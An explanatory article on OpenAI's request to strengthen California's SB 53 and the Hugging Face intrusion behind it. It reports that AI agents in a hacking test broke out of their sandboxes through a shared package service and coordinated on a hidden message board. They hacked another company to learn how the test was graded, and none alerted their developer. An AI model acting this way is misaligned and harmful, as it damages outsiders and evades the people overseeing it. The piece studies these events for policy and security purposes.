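# OpenAI's call for lifecycle cybersecurity requirements in California's SB 53

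## What OpenAI asked for and the law it wants to change

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, the state's safety law for the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a handful of large AI companies to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, follow what they publish, and report certain serious incidents to the state. OpenAI wanted the law to do more during a model's development, particularly about models that get around the developer's own security.

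OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles the company's dealings with governments, made the request in a LinkedIn post. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) date the post to a Friday, though many reports are dated 22 August or later. The Next Web reported that no other major AI lab had yet called for changes to the law. A month before the post, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source AI.

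### Two requests in one post

The post contained a request about monitoring and a request about cybersecurity, and it's easy to run them together.

OpenAI called for "requiring monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. (Frontier models are, roughly, the largest and most capable ones.) OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover a model that breaks into another company's servers and reads private files, but probably not one that breaks out of its own test environment without touching anyone else's secrets. The word "could" widens the definition a little, since it seems to include attempts and near misses.

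On cybersecurity, OpenAI asked for "strengthening cybersecurity protections throughout the model-development lifecycle", specifically to stop frontier models from "circumventing internal security controls".

That purpose is unusual because security rules for AI companies are usually meant to prevent theft, whether by a foreign intelligence service or by an employee who walks out with a copy of the model. SB 53's existing cybersecurity provision is also aimed at theft. OpenAI was asking for internal security controls that hold when the model itself tries to get past them. These controls are the technical limits that a developer places on what people and models can reach inside its systems, such as which machines a program can connect to, which passwords it can read, and which files it can change.

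The two requests also apply at different stages of an incident. A model under test normally has to get past its developer's controls before it can reach anyone else's. Better internal security would stop the model from escaping, while monitoring of the kind OpenAI described would detect any harm to outsiders if it did escape.

### What OpenAI left open

In the wording that the press quoted from its post, OpenAI named no particular controls, offered no statutory text, and didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that fell short. It used "requiring" in its monitoring request but only "strengthening" in its cybersecurity request. "Strengthening" could mean a new legal duty with specified measures or just one more topic for companies to write about in their safety documents. Quiroz-Gutierrez read it as a call for the law to mandate stronger cybersecurity requirements,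 which is the natural reading but not the only possible one.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a letter to lawmakers or a draft amendment on SB 53 to accompany the post. A week later it published a letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), but the letter supports a bill on children's use of companion chatbots.

OpenAI appears to have asked for more than its August post contained. In its newsletter that week, it described the monitoring and cybersecurity requests as coming "among other provisions", without listing the others. One of these was probably a duty to notify victims. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that OpenAI had "advocated in California" for such a duty. A company would have to give another organisation prompt written notice if the company's model, during development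 or evaluation, circumvented that organisation's security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. This is much closer to statutory language than anything in the August post, so OpenAI may well have given someone in Sacramento a fuller version. It adds detail to the monitoring request but not to the wording on internal controls.

OpenAI's description of its own practices is the best clue to what it meant by "protections". Lehane listed safeguards "across the model-development lifecycle", nearly the phrase from the post, including stronger isolation for research workloads and wider monitoring of models that use tools during training and evaluation. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models in training regardless of what California did. The newsletter contains most of the answer, since OpenAI wrote there that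 it was expanding monitoring and applying safeguards "earlier in training and across more internal testing". These practices are voluntary, so OpenAI is not obliged to continue them, and they do not bind its competitors.

OpenAI made the request as part of a broader strategy it calls reverse federalism, in which states pass compatible AI laws while Congress debates, and Congress later turns their common core into a national standard. OpenAI wrote in its post, "Harmonization does not mean freezing safety requirements in place" (quoted in Willing, 2026, *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern AI*). This addresses the worry that a company with this strategy would want state laws to stay the same once they match.

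OpenAI's view of what belongs in state law had changed. Five weeks before the post, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, gave a short list of core elements on which states should align: a documented safety framework with published risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He mentioned "strong security standards" only later, among the requirements for a federal framework, and warned the states against "policy creep". By 21 August, OpenAI was counting security among SB 53's core protections and asking the state to strengthen it. In between, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and in the passage Willing quotes, it wrote of incorporating "lessons from real-world events".

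### How a developer builds a frontier model

The phrase "throughout the model-development lifecycle" covers many stages, and a model's opportunities to get around its developer's controls differ greatly among them.

A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine what output the model produces for a given input. Training adjusts these numbers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it, which is why much of AI security is about preventing their theft.

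In the initial training run, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. At this stage the model normally only predicts text. It has no tools or network connection, so there is little for it to circumvent, but there is still plenty that a thief could steal.

The developer then refines the model for particular kinds of work, a stage called post-training. Capability gains increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific review. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader scores the result. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer repeats this process many times.

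Reinforcement learning adds security risks for two reasons. First, the model practises real tasks by running code, opening files and sometimes calling other services. Second, the algorithm rewards a high score however the model achieved it, so if a flaw in the environment offers a shortcut, training can strengthen the habit of taking shortcuts. OpenAI treated this stage as sensitive enough to interrupt. In August it reported that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and it was still holding back the biggest such run it had planned.

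Developers therefore run such work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files, and they block its network access or limit it to a few approved services. Sandboxes are software, so they have bugs too, and a model that is good at finding bugs in other programs may also be good at finding them in the sandbox.

Developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities and behavior, both during and after training. Some measure dangerous abilities such as hacking. A serious hacking test needs realistic tools and targets, and the testers may switch off the refusals that ordinary users would meet. So a developer may run its most capable model with the weakest restraints on a network that also holds the developer's own valuable systems.

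Before releasing a new model, a company often has its staff use it to write code or run experiments. This can give the model access to company code and credentials that customers' copies would not have. The company then releases the model, usually through an app or a paid programming interface, and repeats parts of this cycle when it updates the model.

Developers already spread safeguards over several of these stages so that the failure of one does not have to be disastrous. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth and lists training, deployment and monitoring after deployment as the stages to combine. Internal testing and internal use do not fit neatly into any of those stages, and the Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal test.

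### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California had already considered imposing security duties at the start of development in SB 1047, a bill state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, one of its most disputed provisions required developers to put safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability in place before initial training of a covered model. The bill also included annual independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, rising to 30%.

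OpenAI opposed that bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that AI needed a "clear federal framework", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The letter is dated 21 August 2024, exactly two years before the LinkedIn post.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He wrote in his veto message, which a California State Assembly analysis quotes, that "Safety protocols must be adopted", but he objected that the bill lacked a basis in "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He convened an expert working group to supply one, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on its recommendations. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 before it passed by limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to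 $1 million. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill.

SB 53 left out an earlier requirement for cybersecurity protections before training. OpenAI's request would restore a cybersecurity duty at roughly that stage, but the stated concern is now the model's own behaviour.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Wiener did not introduce SB 53 until 7 January 2025, as the legislative record in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* confirms. Press coverage of the August post often confuses the two bills. Engadget, for example, wrote that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2024. Accounts of how OpenAI dealt with SB 53 in 2025 differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that it lobbied against the bill, while The Next Web says only that OpenAI did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it.

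### Whom SB 53 covers and what it requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to train one. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million together with their affiliates. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies at about five to eight, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among them. (The same article has it that no existing model reaches the computing threshold. Both statements can't easily be true, since a company with no frontier model finished or in training is not a frontier developer at all.)

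Nearly everything in the law turns on catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's evasion of its developer's control. There are four main duties:

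- A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk.
- Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, and a large one must add summaries of its risk assessments.
- Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, one of four kinds of event that the law defines, to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it.
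- No frontier developer may silence or punish employees responsible for managing these risks when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law through the channels it protects.

The state's attorney general alone can sue to enforce the first three, for up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the primary purpose is for the third party to help develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore train a model, test it and use it in-house for months without having to publish a transparency report. However, the company's framework must address risks from internal use of its models. The company must describe its approach to those risks and follow it, but can choose its own controls. Future of Privacy Forum's description of SB 53 as focused on the deployment stage is therefore fair for the reports but slightly too strong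 for the law as a whole.

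## The hacking incidents and test results behind the request

Rules that apply only from a model's release, such as SB 53's transparency reporting requirement, would not have covered the model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. OpenAI never planned to release that model, a research prototype that a small number of staff used internally. It got into another company's systems during a routine test.

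OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 gives the fullest account of the intrusion. OpenAI was investigating its own failure, but it had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings and let three outside researchers examine how the models behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by staff of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups. The researchers took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information, and they looked mainly at the week of 7 to 13 July. The evidence about that week is therefore fairly good, but we mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the earlier warnings and its response.

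### A hacking test with reduced safeguards

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find security flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI left out the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products and ran the models with what it called "reduced cyber refusals" in its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). Isolation was therefore nearly the only protection for everyone else.

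Each agent, a running copy of a model with tools and a task, worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. Most agents were not supposed to have contact with one another. However, the sandboxes could all fetch software packages from one shared service. That service could reach the internet, and the agents used it to get out of their sandboxes.

OpenAI did not say in its 21 July disclosure how many models took part in the intrusion. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a stronger "pre-release model", which sounded like an upcoming product. A week later OpenAI explained that the second model was an internal prototype. According to the August report, two models took part. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but with safeguards that were absent from the test. The prototype was about the same size, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Greenblatt (2026),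 summarising the outside investigation, put GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%.

### Warnings in May and June

The incidents began during training, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried and failed to get internet access by attacking the package service. On 12 May another agent left a note in the same service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board.

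By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI, the people who later led the security response did not know about the board or grasp its significance.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning of its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

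That decision looks very bad now, because the responders already knew the most important fact, that agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure and not just their assigned targets. It was perhaps easier to make at the time, since a hacking test sets off alarms that look like hacking, and staff can get used to them.

The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded the package service and knocked it offline on 4 July. This time responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control. They took the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early on 8 July.

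OpenAI published two documents about these events on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

### From the sandbox into Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that began on 8 July. By that evening, one of them had started a new message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used it over the following days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

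On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public, and it posted them to the board. On 11 July agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers for the first time. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several of the company's computing clusters. By 13 July they had:

- run code on 41 production servers and taken full control of at least one
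- obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data
- downloaded four private code repositories.

They also used a customer's account on another, unnamed service, and broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not breached.

OpenAI's July disclosure described models going to "extreme lengths" to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents hacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the test's grader worked. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Within hours the agents had a way to produce the correct answer to any task by cheating, but their messages show that they expected the grader to check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's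 version of the grader made no such check, so the hack did not improve their scores.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but then joined in. Some refused, and a few interfered with the transfer of private data. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. This finding matters more for security because it means a developer can't count on one copy of a model to report another.

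### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise. On 16 July the company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company's log of the attacker's actions contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face didn't yet know which model was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

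The next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Investigators stopped the ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own break-in. On 21 July OpenAI publicly disclosed what had happened, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

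The July disclosure credits OpenAI's security team with discovering the "anomalous activity internally". This is true of the 19 July alert, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and Hugging Face had already contained and publicly disclosed the intrusion by then. OpenAI's monitoring had produced warnings in June and early July, but it did not lead anyone at OpenAI to discover the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

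Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, could read 956 stored secrets. On 19 July, in a separate test, a third model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator control of the package service. This model came from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next major model. OpenAI has repeatedly pointed out that Astra itself had no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but the behaviour was not limited to one unusual prototype.

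### How training contributed

OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that it had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, got the original, and copied it into its answer. The grader gave the copy a high score, which reinforced the behaviour. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents both became more frequent over one of the training runs that produced the prototype.

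The prototype had also trained during the weeks when the first message board existed. By the time it was given impossible tasks in ExploitGym, it had already practised some of what it would do there.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. It also reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, afterwards and with the incident in mind, so I would not rely heavily on the exact figure. If it is roughly right, OpenAI had a fairly effective protection that it was using for paying customers but not for its own riskiest tests.

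### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

While it was still investigating, OpenAI found that its next model might be considerably better at hacking. The company rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, a policy it wrote for itself in 2023. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached the "High" level for cybersecurity. The level above is "Critical", and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to qualify:

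- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's August finding was more tentative than some accounts suggest. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 18 August, three days before the SB 53 request, it still wrote that Astra "may meet" the threshold. It first stated firmly that Astra met the threshold on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then outside experts and staff had evidence beyond benchmark scores. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

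OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a Critical rating, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI also tested whether its models would hack without permission, as distinct from whether they could. It built the test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI modelled the test on an incident it already understood, so the result may not hold for temptations nobody has anticipated. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by Astra as a separate danger from criminal misuse, one that applies during development as well as after release.

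The intrusion and the Astra results together led OpenAI to stop a good deal of its own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the other August documents describe several overlapping pauses:

- Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let work resume case by case.
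- On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype behind the intrusion.
- It paused reinforcement learning on its upcoming models for two weeks.
- From 7 August it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Much of that work was still waiting on 18 August.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, a week after the SB 53 request.

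When OpenAI asked California to strengthen security during development, it was already strengthening its own, at what it described as "great cost and delays" to its research. Its biggest training run was paused at the time.

### The UK institute's test results

The best outside evidence on these models' hacking ability came later, on 1 December. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a simulated company network and the hardest the government institute had built. Its designers planted no way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete a much easier simulation, of a small and weakly defended network.

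GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The task was easier than a real attack because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The institute says the results don't reflect what the public versions would do.

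The institute's simulated tests may be a better guide to what could happen inside a developer, because OpenAI also ran ExploitGym with safeguards reduced, and its agents also began with some access, through shared credentials for the package service. Unlike the simulated network, OpenAI's test had people watching, but on 27 June they let it continue. The institute's evidence is limited to simulations and to OpenAI's models. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy but had taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so a developer can't treat a failed run on a hard test as proof that its sandbox will hold.

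In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside tester, the security company Irregular, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate on the challenges Irregular labels hard was 39%, up from 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier.

### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, attacked outsiders during testing. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic still judged the behaviour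 misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

OpenAI's models broke through a barrier the company had built, but in Anthropic's tests the barrier to the internet was missing. This difference affects how well OpenAI's request covers the two incidents. OpenAI asked for protections against models "circumventing internal security controls", which, read literally, describes its own incident well but fits Anthropic's poorly. OpenAI's monitoring request fits both, since in both cases models got past the security of somebody outside the company.

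Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's August report on Meta and The Indian Express's September report on Google. The day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, it described another case, in which it paused a pre-release model that had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The AI Security Institute, an independent tester, has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during a cyber testing exercise that put seven models through 122 runs.

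### Harm before release

Hugging Face had not bought the prototype, agreed to the test or known it was taking place, but it still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and call in forensic specialists. Most debate about AI safety law concerns what customers might do with a released model, but in this case a model with no customers harmed an outsider. The causes were training that rewarded cheating and a test environment that failed to contain the models.

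Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes researchers who doubt that stronger security controls alone would stop similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI plans to combine security with monitoring and changes to how it trains models. This weakens the case for relying on the requested cybersecurity requirements alone, but it is hardly a reason to drop them.

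Officials had begun to act before OpenAI's LinkedIn post. On 23 July, two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress and named the incident as an example. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Much of what they and everyone else know comes from OpenAI's choice to publish, since, as Platformer noted, nobody had required it to release that level of detail. (Whether SB 53 required a confidential report to the state is a separate question.)

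The federal bill also shows how easily a law can miss this kind of event. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders and to report certain serious incidents. But the reporting duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, and ExploitGym was a structured test. The draft is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack and three days before Hugging Face told anyone about it.

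## What SB 53 already requires on security and incidents

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion to the state, though the question is less clear-cut than officials and the press have suggested. The law leaves nearly every security decision to the developer.

Almost all of the relevant provisions are in sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of California's Business and Professions Code.

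### Protecting the weights and managing the model

Section 22757.12(a) lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer's framework must cover. One, in paragraph (7), is cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Those parties would include a foreign intelligence service that copies the weights or one of the developer's own engineers who tampers with them.

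Because the provision covers "unreleased" weights, it applies during much of the development lifecycle, including training and testing. It probably still applies after a commercial launch, because a company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights to itself. But the provision protects only weights. An agent that reads stored passwords, takes over a package service or finds a route to the internet has not modified or transferred any weights. A developer could therefore comply fully with paragraph (7) without having a plan for what OpenAI's agents did in July.

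(A model that copied its own weights to an outside server might conceivably count as an "internal party". The word usually means a person or an organisation, though, and nothing in the law's definitions extends it to models.)

Paragraph (10) does cover the model's own conduct. It requires the framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". OpenAI's August wording about models "circumventing internal security controls" is very close to this, so OpenAI was partly asking to strengthen an existing requirement.

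The main limit of paragraph (10) is that it covers only catastrophic risk. A developer has to plan for a model that evades oversight and contributes to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, but not for one that breaks into a single company and copies four code repositories. The same sandbox would often prevent both, so a developer that takes the larger risk seriously gets some protection against the smaller one. But a developer that rates the catastrophic risk as low can justify light controls, and the law doesn't require it to guard against smaller harms.

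It is also unclear what counts as internal use, because SB 53 does not define the term. The definition of catastrophic risk in section 22757.11(c) lists a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model as separate activities, so a company could argue that a model in training or under test is still in development and not yet in use. That argument looks weak for ExploitGym, since launching tens of thousands of agents on a company's own network is use in any ordinary sense. It is stronger for the incidents in May, which happened during training.

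"Oversight mechanisms" may also be a narrow term. It clearly covers a monitoring tool but may not cover a blocked network connection. Legislators used a broader phrase, "controls or monitoring", when they defined a critical safety incident.

Paragraphs (2), (3) and (4) help a little. Paragraphs (2) and (3) require the framework to cover how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, and neither is limited to internal use. Paragraph (4) requires it to cover how the developer reviews its mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the prototype that did most of the hacking, so a company in OpenAI's position could say that extensive internal use had never begun.

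Under section 22757.12(d), a large developer must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI warned the state about anything relevant before July.

### A rulebook that the developer writes

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators voting on the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), notes that the bill does not set particular standards for what developers disclose. A company with a weak security programme could in principle satisfy paragraph (7) by describing the programme honestly.

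What gives the framework legal force is the developer's duty to comply with it. Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement that the law prohibits
- fails to report a critical safety incident
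- fails to comply with its own framework.

The law has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a month of lax security would be one violation or thirty. It also has no civil penalty for frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold, although they too must report incidents.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because it is much easier to show that a developer broke a promise to cut off every test environment from the internet than a promise of "appropriate isolation." A developer can also change its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. It can redact the published version to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity, either of which is a likely reason to withhold details of its security controls. It must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, but SB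 53 gives the state no authority to review what the company removed, as San Francisco Public Press reported when Newsom signed the law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the state trusts the companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies are then meant to verify the companies' claims. So far, the verification part is much less developed than the rest, as SB 53 requires no independent audit and gives no agency the power to inspect.

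### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, OpenAI was in a public dispute over whether it had followed its own framework. In early February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

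The disputed safeguards were meant to protect against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI's request six months later was also about protection from the model itself.

OpenAI denied any violation. It said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the opinion of internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

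OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model. If that clarification changed what the framework required, OpenAI arguably had to publish a modified framework and justify the change. Otherwise, OpenAI's reading has to rest on the original wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. SB 53's ban on misleading statements excuses some statements made reasonably and in good faith, but the law has no equivalent exception for a company that fails to follow its framework.

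Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced a finding, settlement or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex since. So no court has decided who gets to interpret an unclear framework, and until one does, OpenAI's own interpretation prevails in practice.

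Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds like a violation of SB 53. But its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53's penalty section, 22757.15, which provides only for a fine. Bonta may have wanted stronger remedies. He is asking a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from its allegedly risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified.

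SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies in place. Advocacy groups can't sue for the law's penalties, and that month they also turned to unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants.

### Which incidents a developer must report

Section 22757.11(d) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

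- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This category has an exception for certain evaluations.

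Section 22757.13(c) requires the developer to report such an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If Cal OES designates an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard, the developer can comply with that instead.

The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If someone steals a model's weights and seems about to use them to hurt people, the theft does not fit the weights category until someone is hurt. It probably fits no other category either, so neither deadline applies when a warning would be most useful.

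Reporting an incident to Cal OES also doesn't make it public, since reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Even if OpenAI had been required to report the intrusion, the public and Hugging Face would not have learned of it from the report alone.

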